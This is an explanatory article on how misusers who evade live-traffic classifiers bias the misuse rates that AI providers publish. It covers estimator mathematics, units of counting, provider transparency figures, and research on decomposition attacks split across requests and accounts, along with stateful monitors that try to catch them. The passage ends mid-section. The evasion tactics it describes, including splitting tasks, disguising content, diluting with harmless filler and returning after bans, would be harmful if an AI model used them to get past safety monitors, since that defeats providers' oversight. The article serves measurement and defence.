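# How misusers who evade live-traffic classifiers distort measured AI misuse rates

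## How a misuse rate is obtained from live traffic

The misuse rate of an AI service is the share of its use that goes to purposes the provider forbids as harmful, such as fraud, malicious hacking, covert propaganda and the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, handle far more conversations than their staff could read, so they run live-traffic classifiers. These models score requests, replies or whole conversations on a deployed service for signs of misuse. Reviewers or further automated checks examine what the classifiers flag, and the company warns or bans the users it holds responsible. Much of the evidence outsiders have about how often people misuse AI comes from counts of these cases.

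Some misusers know that classifiers are running and change their behaviour to avoid triggering them. The activity of these adaptive misusers is either missing from the count or distorted in it, so the measured rate is usually too low. The size of the underestimate depends partly on how the provider calculates the rate and what it counts as one case.

### From one request to a published number

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a text message that poses as the recipient's bank. A classifier processes the request, and perhaps the reply, and produces a score. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, some steered by written instructions and some with extra training for the job. Anthropic can run several on the same conversation, each for one type of violation. A kind of harm with no classifier of its own may get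 no score at all.

The provider picks a threshold and flags only the requests, sessions or accounts whose scores exceed it. A flag marks possible misuse that no human has confirmed yet.

Besides classifiers, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists reasoning models, blocklists, user reports, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. User reports probably help less here than on a social network, because the misuser is often the only person in a private chat with a model, and the victim of the fake bank message may never learn that a chatbot wrote it.

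The next step is review. OpenAI says its team "may review" flagged content, so some flags may go unread. A reviewer who opens the bank message has to decide whether the user is a fraudster or a bank employee preparing a training exercise, and the text may fit both. "Confirmed" misuse therefore means that a reviewer, or a second automated check, judged it to be misuse, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

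If the reviewer decides against the user, OpenAI may issue a warning, limit the account or terminate it, based on the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. The user can appeal, and a successful appeal reverses the action. The case's place in a published number is settled only after these steps, and some cases are still left out. For example, a total of banned accounts does not include a fraudster who received only a warning.

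### What the classifier catches and what it misses

The observed misuse rate is the number of confirmed misuse cases divided by the number of units counted. The true misuse rate is the share of those units that are misuse, whether or not anyone noticed. Sensitivity (also called recall) is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of legitimate use that it leaves unflagged.

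In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 requests in a week, of which 1,000 are misuse, so the true rate is 0.1%. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 800 of the misuse requests and 999 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. More than half of the flags are false alarms, which is a good reason to have reviewers check them. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they confirm 800 cases and the observed rate is 0.08%.

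Suppose the reviewers cannot keep up, so the provider raises the threshold. Sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 99.99%. False alarms drop to about 100, but the observed rate also drops, to 0.06%. Anyone comparing the two rates would conclude that misuse had fallen by a quarter, even though users did the same things in both weeks.

Reviewers see the false alarms because the classifier flags them, but they don't see the 200 or 400 missed requests, which look like ordinary use among the rest of the unflagged traffic. A formula can estimate the true misuse rate from the observed one, but using it requires knowing the classifier's sensitivity to the misuse that occurs in live traffic, including misuse by people trying to evade the classifier.

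### What counts as one case

Every rate also needs a unit of counting, which can be a request, a session (a single conversation), an account, or an actor (the person or organisation behind one or more accounts). The choice of unit can change the measured rate more than the quality of the classifier does.

Another hypothetical service handles 1,000,000 requests in one month, in 100,000 sessions from 10,000 accounts. One fraudster holds four of those accounts and uses them to make 3,000 requests in 200 sessions, all for the fraud. Everyone else is honest and has one account each, so there are 9,997 actors. The classifiers flag 60 of the fraudster's requests, and the reviewers confirm all 60. These requests come from 12 sessions on two of the four accounts.

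| Unit | All units | Misuse | True rate | Confirmed | Observed rate | Share of misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 0.006% | 2% |
| Session | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 12 | 0.012% | 6% |
| Account | 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 2 | 0.02% | 50% |
| Actor | 9,997 | 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% | 100% |

Every row covers the same month's events, but the true rate differs thirtyfold between the top and bottom rows. The observed rate is one-fiftieth of the true rate when counted by request, but equals it when counted by actor. The provider could correctly say either that it missed 98% of the misuse that month or that it caught every misuser.

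The bottom row holds only if the provider has linkage, meaning evidence that the two accounts belong to one actor. Without it, the provider would count one fraudster as two, and the observed rate by actor would be double the true rate. So an observed rate can also be too high, even when the classifier misses most misuse.

The top row also depends on a decision to count all 3,000 requests as misuse because of what the fraudster wanted them for. Many of them might be requests to fix a sentence or format a list, and a provider that counted only requests that look harmful in themselves would start from a much smaller numerator.

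Published figures have the same problem. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that when the company takes several actions on one piece of violating content, such as removing it and terminating the account, it reports each action separately, so the number of actions is higher than the number of items. OpenAI also counts warnings as suspensions of service in that report, so a reader who assumed that every suspension cut a user off from ChatGPT would overestimate how many users lost access.

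Both companies also report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearinghouse that passes reports on to the police. OpenAI notes that several reports may concern the same user or item. Its *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for January to June 2026, so the numbers of reports and items can be close.

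Anthropic changed the unit it counts between editions of its Transparency Hub, a web page of enforcement figures. It listed 5,005 pieces of content for the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 15,079 reports for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The second figure is about three times the first, but some of the increase could come from the switch from pieces of content to reports. Hash-matching accounted for 12,614 of the 15,079 reports, and a classifier for material not yet in any database accounted for 2,018, so most of the reports were of images already identified elsewhere.

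The ratio of accounts to actors can be much higher than four to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes businesses that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts. If Anthropic banned them all, that would add more than 20,000 cases to a count of accounts but only one to a count of network operators.

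### What providers publish

The most prominent public number is Anthropic's half-yearly total of banned accounts. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts from July to December 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 690,000 in the following six months (Anthropic, 2025). The total rose to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, January 2026). The newest total, for January to June 2026, is 11.4 million, almost eight times the previous one (Anthropic, July 2026).

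The hub gives this count without the number of active accounts, a breakdown by reason or an explanation of the jump. The total also covers more than the kind of misuse discussed here, because Anthropic may ban an account for breaking its Usage Policy, its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on supported regions. Someone who signed up for homework help from a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude could be among the 11.4 million. The two editions from 2025 mentioned only the Usage Policy. It is unclear whether Anthropic changed what it counts or only how it describes the count, so the totals are hard to compare over time.

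An eightfold rise could come from more misusers, more users of every kind, better detection, a crackdown on use from unsupported regions, or the same people opening new accounts after each ban. The total alone is not enough to tell these causes apart, or to conclude that misuse rose eightfold or that Anthropic now misses less of it.

Appeals provide a partial check on mistaken bans. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals and 0.4% of all bans. In the previous half-year, it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of the appeals. Mistaken bans may well have become more common, although the people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned. There is no comparable check for missed cases, because misusers who were never banned have no ban to appeal.

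OpenAI's main transparency page does not give a total of banned accounts to compare with Anthropic's. It covers child-safety reports and government requests for user data, and links to the EU reports. Even if it gave a total, a comparison would be risky, because OpenAI warns in its EU cover letter that differences in services, user behaviour and reporting scope may make such data incomparable between companies or between periods.

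One recent figure does have a denominator, but it is revenue. In its S-1, the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public, Anthropic estimated that customers whose use violated company rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A reseller that pays for a vast number of requests therefore counts heavily, while a person running a small scam on a free account does not count at all. The violations also include breaches of commercial terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), the estimate covers customers whom Anthropic had identified, so this numerator, too, omits those who escaped notice.

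Threat reports are a different kind of publication, made up of case studies that are mostly the work of human investigators. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the investigators' leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic states that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Readers can learn a good deal from them about what capable misusers attempt, but the number of cases in such a report reflects an editorial choice.

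OpenAI's threat reports also cover only selected cases. In an October 2026 report, the company described influence operations that it traced to Russia and Iran, but according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, it did not disclose how many accounts were involved. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can include the two operations in a count of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, so one provider's records can hold only part of an operation, and two providers can each count the same actor.

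Developers also publish safeguard results in system cards, the documents that accompany the release of a new model. A typical result is the share of prepared harmful requests that the model refuses or a classifier catches. Both the numerator and the denominator of this rate are known, but the denominator is a set of test prompts. The rate can help to estimate sensitivity if those prompts resemble what misusers send, but it doesn't show how many misusers there are.

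None of these figures estimates the true misuse rate. Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's transparency pages include a figure for undetected misuse, so a reader who wants one has to estimate it from counts of detected misuse.

### Three kinds of evasion

Anthropic writes in its September 2026 threat report that persistent actors keep testing its safeguards and trying to evade detection. They can do so in three broad ways. They can split a task across requests, sessions or accounts until no single piece looks harmful. They can disguise it by encoding the content or claiming an innocent purpose. Or they can return after a ban, as a probably Russian influence operation did in a case of "recidivism" that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes. Splitting and disguise keep cases out of the numerator, but the requests still count in the denominator as apparently legitimate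 use, so the observed rate falls. Returning after a ban has a mixed effect. Each new ban adds to the total of banned accounts, which can therefore grow while the number of actors stays the same, but the count misses whatever a returning user does on an undetected account. Anyone using a published figure needs to know how large each of these errors is for the unit the provider chose to count.

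## What missed cases do to the rate

Take accounts as the unit of counting, and write π for the true misuse rate, s for the classifier's sensitivity and c for its specificity. Misusers hold a share π of all accounts, and the classifier flags a share s of those. Everyone else holds the remaining 1 − π, and the classifier wrongly flags a share 1 − c of theirs. The flag rate f, meaning the share of all accounts that the classifier flags, is the sum of the two:

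f = πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)

The provider can read f off its own logs, but what it wants is π. Multiplying out gives f = π(s + c − 1) + (1 − c), and therefore

π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen developed it for medical screening, where the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease. The numerator subtracts the false flags, and the denominator scales the result up to account for the cases the classifier missed.

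If s equals 1 − c, the classifier flags misusers and legitimate users equally often, so the formula's denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about π. The formula can also give a negative estimate. If a provider flags 0.18% of accounts and believes that its specificity is 99.8%, false flags alone should come to about 0.2%, and the estimate is slightly below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the estimator to a language model's judgements of whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and sets negative estimates to zero. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, treat an impossible estimate as evidence that the assumed sensitivity and specificity are wrong. That seems the better approach for misuse rates, because a published zero would look like good news.

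One monitor with almost no sensitivity was the automated quality check on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the check with human review of the same conversations. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged no failures, while the human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. When a monitor flags nothing and its sensitivity may be zero, no correction can recover the true number of failures. The samples were small, the researchers work for a company, and nobody was trying to evade the check, so the figures are weak evidence about misuse.

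The failure happened because the software that issued the final pass or fail never used the notes written by the language model doing the checking. That model had noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. An AI provider could have the same problem if its classifier flags an account and nobody reviews the flag. The s in the formula therefore has to cover every step between the misuse and the count, including review.

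### A service with 2,000 misusers

In a hypothetical service with 1,000,000 accounts, 2,000 belong to misusers with one account each, so the true rate is 0.2%. Of these, 1,400 are ordinary misusers who make no effort to hide, and the classifier flags 90% of them. The other 600 are adaptive, and the classifier flags only 10% of them. Reviewers check every flag and never make a mistake, so they confirm 1,260 + 60 = 1,320 cases. The observed rate is 0.132%, about a third too low.

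Before launch, the provider ran its classifier on a collection of known misuse and measured a sensitivity of 0.90. Because the reviewers have removed every false flag, the specificity of the whole process is 1, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator reduces to the confirmed cases divided by the sensitivity. The estimate is therefore 1,320 / 0.90, or 1,467 misusers, which is still 27% below the true number.

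The error is in the 0.90, which is the sensitivity for ordinary misusers only. The sensitivity across all 2,000 misusers is 1,320 / 2,000 = 0.66, and dividing by 0.66 would give the right answer. But the provider can't calculate 0.66 without information about the 680 misusers it missed, for example from a random sample of unflagged accounts or a second, independent list of misusers.

Now suppose that knowledge of how to avoid the classifier spreads, and a month later 1,200 of the same 2,000 misusers are adaptive.

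| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary misusers | 1,400 | 800 |
| Ordinary misusers confirmed | 1,260 | 720 |
| Adaptive misusers | 600 | 1,200 |
| Adaptive misusers confirmed | 60 | 120 |
| All confirmed cases | 1,320 | 840 |
| Actual sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Estimate if the provider assumes 0.90 | 1,467 | 933 |

Confirmed cases fall by 36% with no drop in misuse. The correction divides both months by 0.90, which leaves the 36% fall unchanged. The same drop in sensitivity could also hide an increase in misuse. At a sensitivity of 0.42, it would take about 3,143 misusers to produce the first month's 1,320 confirmed cases, so misuse could have risen by 57% while the count stayed flat.

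If a is the share of misusers who are adaptive, the classifier's sensitivity in this example is 0.90 − 0.80a. For every additional ten percentage points of misusers who learn to avoid the classifier, its sensitivity falls by eight points, even though it still catches 90% of those who don't try to hide.

A provider could also overcorrect. If it tested the classifier only on evasive behaviour, it would measure a sensitivity of 0.10. Dividing the first month's 1,320 cases by 0.10 would give 13,200 misusers, more than six times the true number. The uncorrected count would have been much closer. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the mixture of behaviour in the test resembles the mixture in live traffic, so a test that is too hard can mislead as much as one that is too easy.

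### Why a tested sensitivity goes out of date

All classifiers make mistakes, but statisticians can usually measure the error rates once and correct for them afterwards. The correction still works if the amount of misuse changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that grade other models' answers, shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased when the share of correct answers in the human-labelled data differs from the share in the data of interest. In the invented service, a provider that somehow knew the figure of 0.66 could use it whether there were 2,000 misusers or 4,000, as long as 30% of them were adaptive.

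As Lee and colleagues state, the result depends on the assumption that the grader's error rates, given the true answer, are the same in both sets of data. They consider this reasonable because the same model grades both with the same instructions. The assumption is much less reasonable for a live-traffic classifier. The invented provider used the same classifier in both months, but its sensitivity fell from 0.66 to 0.42 because the misusers changed.

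Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave the original formal account of this problem. They objected that existing methods for "concept drift", in which the data change gradually over time, do not allow the change "to be a function of the classifier itself". Spammers had learned to get past the early email filters, and once the filters' makers dealt with one trick, that success gave the spammers a reason to turn to another, which they did.

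They modelled this as a game between a filter and a spammer. The spammer can alter spam but not anyone else's email, so the share of messages that are spam stays the same and legitimate messages do not change. In the terms used above, π and c stay constant while s falls. To anyone watching the flag rate, a fall in s looks just like a fall in π.

The experiments used a mailing-list archive of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, for a sensitivity of about 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. A simulated spammer who knew exactly how the filter worked then added as many as 20 words to each spam message. The filter missed all 481 but still blocked only 2 legitimate messages, so complaints about lost email would not have revealed the failure.

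Applied to these numbers, the Rogan-Gladen estimator with the original sensitivity and specificity recovers the correct spam rate of 16.6% for the unaltered messages. With the same two values, it estimates a rate just below zero for the altered messages, although they contain the same amount of spam.

Ordinary change did far less damage than deliberate evasion. Dalvi and colleagues also tested filters trained on the mailing list on a different collection of email, where they did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. This is one small comparison, but it suggests why a provider used to ordinary drift may worry too little about deliberate evasion.

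A sensitivity of zero is close to the worst case, though. Real misusers rarely know everything about a classifier, and Dalvi and colleagues, who assume full knowledge, acknowledge that this is unlikely in practice. Evasion can also make a message less useful to its sender. In their model, the spammer stops altering a message once the changes would lose more than getting through would gain, because an advertisement that no longer sells the product is useless. When Dalvi and colleagues allowed the spammer only to replace words with synonyms, the filter still caught 73 of the 481 messages, or 15%.

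Later work still assumed an adaptive opponent but limited what it could know or do. Huang, Joseph and colleagues discuss how these limits depend on the application in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) tests a classifier of file paths against an opponent who sees only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and can make only small changes. It argues that anyone testing a detector of illegal activity should expect an intelligent opponent instead of assuming that future data will resemble past data.

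Misusers of AI services probably face similar limits. Hiding a request takes effort and may make the answer less useful, so many people won't bother. Those who do likely have the most to gain, so the 680 missed accounts in the invented service could well be doing more harm per account than the 1,320 confirmed ones.

Even if the provider measured sensitivity again every month on its latest confirmed cases, the estimate would still be too high, because the people who avoided the classifier are mostly missing from those cases. In the first month, 1,260 of the 1,320 confirmed misusers are ordinary, or 95%, compared with 70% of all misusers. A test collection with the proportions of the confirmed cases would show a sensitivity of about 0.86, which is better than 0.90 but still far from 0.66.

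Even a correct measurement of a classifier's sensitivity may not stay correct for long. Dalvi and colleagues ran a version of the game in which the filter and the spammer kept responding to each other, and in one scenario the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Responses on a real service would be slower and messier, but a provider that updates its classifier after measuring its sensitivity also risks relying on an outdated measurement.

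An outdated sensitivity figure distorts the estimate more when the classifier's true sensitivity is low, even if the figure is off by the same five percentage points. If the true sensitivity is 0.90 and the provider assumes 0.85, its estimate from reviewed cases is about 6% too high. If the true sensitivity is 0.10 and the provider assumes 0.05, the estimate is twice the real number. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses this amplification for language models used as graders and recommends reporting Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) before trusting any corrected figure.

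Fiedler also shows that error rates can differ a lot even without an adversary. When the model Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In simulations, using one model's error rates to correct both models' scores could make the comparison worse than leaving the scores uncorrected. With the real biology answers, a corrected comparison ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. A provider that applies one sensitivity to two months makes the same kind of comparison, and misusers have a reason to make the months differ.

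Edwards and colleagues say the largest barrier to using the estimator may be the lack of suitable information about sensitivity and specificity. These values must be "transportable", meaning they also hold for the population under study. When no such values are available, Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible ones. For the first month's 1,320 cases, sensitivities between 0.90 and 0.42 give estimates of 1,467 to 3,143 misusers. This range is wide, but it includes the true number, while the single estimate of 1,467 is too low.

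### When the rate is too high

So far the reviewers have removed every false flag, but a count of unreviewed flags would also include false flags. The invented service has 998,000 legitimate accounts. The classifier wrongly flags 499 of them at a specificity of 0.9995 and 998 at a specificity of 0.999.

In the first month, flags therefore total 1,819 at the higher specificity and 2,318 at the lower. The second total is 16% above the true number of misusers, even though the classifier missed a third of them. Someone who assumed that evasion always makes a measured rate too low would adjust this total upwards and increase the error.

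The flag rate is too low when the classifier misses more misusers than it wrongly flags legitimate users:

π(1 − s) > (1 − π)(1 − c)

The classifier missed 680 misusers in the first month, so the count is too low if there were 499 false flags and too high if there were 998. Misses and false flags cancel at a specificity of about 0.9993. Lee and colleagues express the same condition as a threshold for the true rate, (1 − c) / (2 − s − c), where s is sensitivity and c is specificity. The raw rate is too low when the true rate is above this threshold and too high when it is below.

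With a sensitivity of 0.66 and a specificity of 0.999, the flag rate overstates misuse when the true rate is below 0.29%, as it is for a service with a true rate of 0.2%. In the second month, the change in the misusers' behaviour lowers the sensitivity to 0.42 and the threshold to 0.17%, so the flag rate for the same service now understates misuse, with 1,838 flags for 2,000 misusers.

The threshold also means that equally accurate classifiers can overstate rare kinds of misuse and understate common ones. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* simulates a test for 20 types of pneumococcal bacteria, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.75% for each type, which puts the threshold at about 1.2%. The raw results were too low for two types and too high for the other 18. If an AI provider ran a separate classifier for each kind of harm and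 published the raw flags, it could understate fraud and overstate biological misuse.

A dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic shows how serious false positives can be when cases are rare. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had been infected, at least 50 times the number of known cases. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) reanalysed the results. The test had been negative for 399 of 401 people known to be uninfected, which suggests a specificity of about 99.5% but doesn't rule out 98.5%. At 98.5%, false positives alone could explain all 50 positive results. The reanalysis gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the infection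 rate.

An AI provider needs to know its specificity even more precisely, because the flag rate is too low at 0.9995 and too high at 0.999. Among 401 accounts known to be legitimate, the expected number of false flags is 0.2 at the first value and 0.4 at the second, so a test of that size could not distinguish them. With 100,000 such accounts, the expected numbers are 50 and 100, which is a clear difference. Legitimate accounts are plentiful, so a provider can probably collect enough if it is willing to pay for careful checking.

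Sensitivity is harder to estimate, and it determines how high the true rate might be. Gelman and Carpenter also analysed the antibody data using more studies of the test, allowing its accuracy to vary between them. Only three of those studies measured sensitivity, so the analysis couldn't rule out that the test missed most infections, and the upper end of the interval rose to 16%. They brought it down to 2.1% by assuming that sensitivity varied much less between studies. That assumption is sensible for an antibody test, because a virus doesn't change in response to being tested for. A provider whose misusers adapt to its classifiers has no such reason to rule out a very low sensitivity.

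Review removes most of the upward error. At a specificity of 0.999, if reviewers confirmed every real case, the first month's count would reach 2,000 only if they also mistakenly confirmed 680 of the 998 false flags. But review does not find the misusers the classifier never flagged. Walter describes the same problem in medicine in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, where doctors usually give the confirmatory test only to people who have already tested positive.

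The condition is simpler for a reviewed count, which is too low if the sensitivity of the whole process is lower than the share of confirmed cases that are real. For example, Anthropic issued 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. Even if 5% of them were mistakes, far more than the 0.4% overturned on appeal, the total would overstate the number of rule-breaking accounts only if Anthropic had caught more than 95% of those accounts.

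## Tasks split across sessions and accounts

The calculations so far assume that a good enough classifier could recognise each case of misuse, but some tasks consist of parts that look no different from legitimate use. In June 2025, OpenAI described schemes in which people appeared to be applying for remote IT jobs under invented identities, much as in earlier schemes connected to North Korea. They used ChatGPT to write résumés, complete coding assignments and answer interview questions. Plenty of honest job-seekers ask for the same help. The fraud was in the false identities and in how the applicants used the answers, and neither has to appear in any one request.

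### When every part is permissible

Suppose a misuser splits a task into ten requests, each of which the provider allows and honest users also make. If the classifier cannot tell the ten from honest requests, it flags each of them at its false-alarm rate, 1 − c. With a specificity of 0.9995, that rate is 0.0005, and the probability that the classifier flags at least one part is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005

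or 0.5%. A thousand such tasks would consist of 10,000 requests and produce about five flags, as many as any other 10,000 harmless-looking requests. Reviewers who opened those five and saw nothing else would find permissible requests and clear them, so the confirmed count would be zero. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can't help either, because s equals 1 − c for these requests.

A task with more parts is more likely to set off a flag by chance. If flags are independent, the probability is about 5% for 100 parts and 39% for 1,000. But such a flag would look like any other false alarm. It would make the misuse count more accurate only if a reviewer looked at what else the same person had been doing.

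Improving the classifier doesn't solve this as long as it scores one request at a time. If a fraudster and an honest applicant send the same interview question, a model that scores only the text has no basis for scoring them differently. Flagging every such question would flag the honest applicants too.

A developer that publishes a misuse rate has to decide which requests to count in the numerator. If it counts only requests that look harmful in themselves, a fraud split into ten harmless-looking requests adds nothing, and the published rate does not cover this kind of misuse. If it counts every request that served the task, the same fraud adds ten times as much to the rate when it is split into 100 requests as when it is split into ten.

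To count each task once, which seems fairer, the provider would also have to sort everyone else's requests into tasks for the denominator, and decide whether a student's 40 questions about an essay are one task or 40. Accounts or actors are probably the most workable units for a rate, since the provider can count the legitimate ones in the same way. It can then report the number of misuse tasks and requests separately. If one person splits a task into ten parts and spreads them over ten accounts, the correct numerator is ten accounts or one actor, depending on the unit. The provider has to judge many requests together to get either figure.

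### Judging a user's requests together

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder split tasks are to detect. They built a benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, from biology and cybersecurity questions that leading models refuse to answer, and had a language model break the questions into harmless-looking parts. For comparison, they also broke up questions that leading models almost always answer. They then tested whether a monitor could tell the two sets of parts apart.

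They reported the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. AUC is also the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1.

Llama-Guard-3-8B, an off-the-shelf safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60 for split requests, not far above guessing. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer something it would normally refuse. Training the classifier on examples of the same attacks raised the AUC to 0.89 for jailbreaks but only 0.76 for split requests.

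None of these figures can go into the formula for the true misuse rate, because an AUC is not a sensitivity. An AUC can be roughly converted to a sensitivity if the scores of harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with the same spread, though real scores won't fit this assumption exactly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, an AUC of 0.60 then corresponds to a sensitivity of about 0.17%, and an AUC of 0.76 to about 1.1%. With a sensitivity of 0.17% per request, the chance of flagging at least one of the ten parts is only about 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for ten harmless requests.

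The test was in some ways harder than classifying live traffic. The harmless parts came from questions on closely related subjects, whereas much ordinary chatbot use has nothing to do with biology or hacking. Llama-Guard-3-8B is also an old, small model, and a provider's own classifiers may well do better. But the trained version had learned from attacks produced in the same way as those in the test, an advantage a provider would not have against new misusers.

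Brown and colleagues then tested a stateful monitor, which judges many requests together. It kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history of 10 to 400 requests and passed them to a model that labelled the user as harmful or benign. With the larger Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for histories. With the trained Llama-Guard-3-8B, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the history seems to help most when the model can work out how the requests fit together.

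Harmless requests mixed into a history made both approaches less reliable. As their share grew, the monitor's precision, the fraction of its flags that were correct, fell. Keeping only the most suspicious requests reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. Harmless filler also directly lowers the misuse rate if it is measured by request, though not if it is measured by account. The same ten misuse requests make up half of a history of 20 requests but only 2.5% of a history of 400.

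The improvement from reading histories depends on the provider being able to trace all of a user's requests to that user, even across sessions, which Brown and colleagues explicitly assume. Someone who uses several accounts may have only a short history on each.

### Finding the parts in different accounts

A monitor without that linkage has to find related requests by their content, and related requests may look unrelated. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project that leads to separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Liao, Wang and colleagues trained a small model to retrieve requests that serve the same purpose, then had another model judge each request together with those retrieved for it.

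With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, recall of harmful requests rose from about 50% with one retrieved neighbour to about 77% with five, while precision stayed above 90%. When Liao and colleagues gave the judges five requests known to come from the same task, recall was still between 62% and 78%, depending on the judge. Better linkage would therefore still leave much misuse uncounted, at least with these models.

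The researchers also tested retrieval by hiding parts of known tasks among 50,000 real user queries and checking whether the closest match to each part came from the same task. Their retriever found a correct match for about 96% of parts, but this fell to 77% when they added similar-looking requests that served other purposes. In the hardest version of the test, retrievers found the right match for 88% to 96% of parts from benign tasks but only 51% to 62% of parts from harmful ones. A provider that checked its linkage mainly on benign tasks, which are easier to obtain, would therefore overestimate how well it could reassemble harmful ones.

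Researchers from the 2025 benchmark later built a monitor that works across accounts as traffic arrives. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the monitor scores each request for suspiciousness and clusters it with similar earlier requests from any account. When a cluster has accumulated enough suspicious material, or a single request scores highly, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. Most requests never reach this last step, which keeps the service fast for most users.

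They tested it on cyberattacks that their own software had split across accounts. A standard monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught nearly all the attacks split within a single conversation but only about 20% of those split across accounts, at modest false-alarm rates. The researchers then mixed the attacks into simulated traffic with 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

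| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor did better in both settings, but Brown and colleagues report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large, and they say it doesn't solve the problem. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each one that belongs to a split attack, so these results may be optimistic for live traffic. However, both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, and a provider could use a stronger model.

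In the column of caught campaigns, a campaign counts as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. A campaign recall of 65.8% could coincide with a much lower recall of requests, so it would be wrong to estimate a misuse rate by dividing a count of flagged requests by 0.658. That figure would suit a count of flagged campaigns better, provided that somebody traces each refusal to its campaign.

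Without review, most of the conversations counted as misuse would be false alarms. One simulated stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, and refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 false alarms. At the same rate, if only one live conversation in 10,000 were harmful, there would be about 147 false alarms for each harmful conversation. Reviewers would have to remove them, and for each flag they might need to read a whole cluster of conversations from different accounts.

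Introducing such a monitor would also make a provider's figures from before and after the change hard to compare. The number of confirmed campaigns would rise even if misuse did not, because the monitor finds more of them. The number of misuse requests could fall, because the monitor caught campaigns about 30% earlier in the tests, and a campaign that ends early makes fewer requests. The misuse rate per request might then fall while the rate per actor rises.

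### The same logs in two different worlds

Better monitors can find more split tasks, but any monitor can learn only so much from the provider's own logs. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish between requests that the provider can attribute to one user and requests whose answers end up with one user. These groupings can differ because people combine answers on their own computers, where the provider can't see them.

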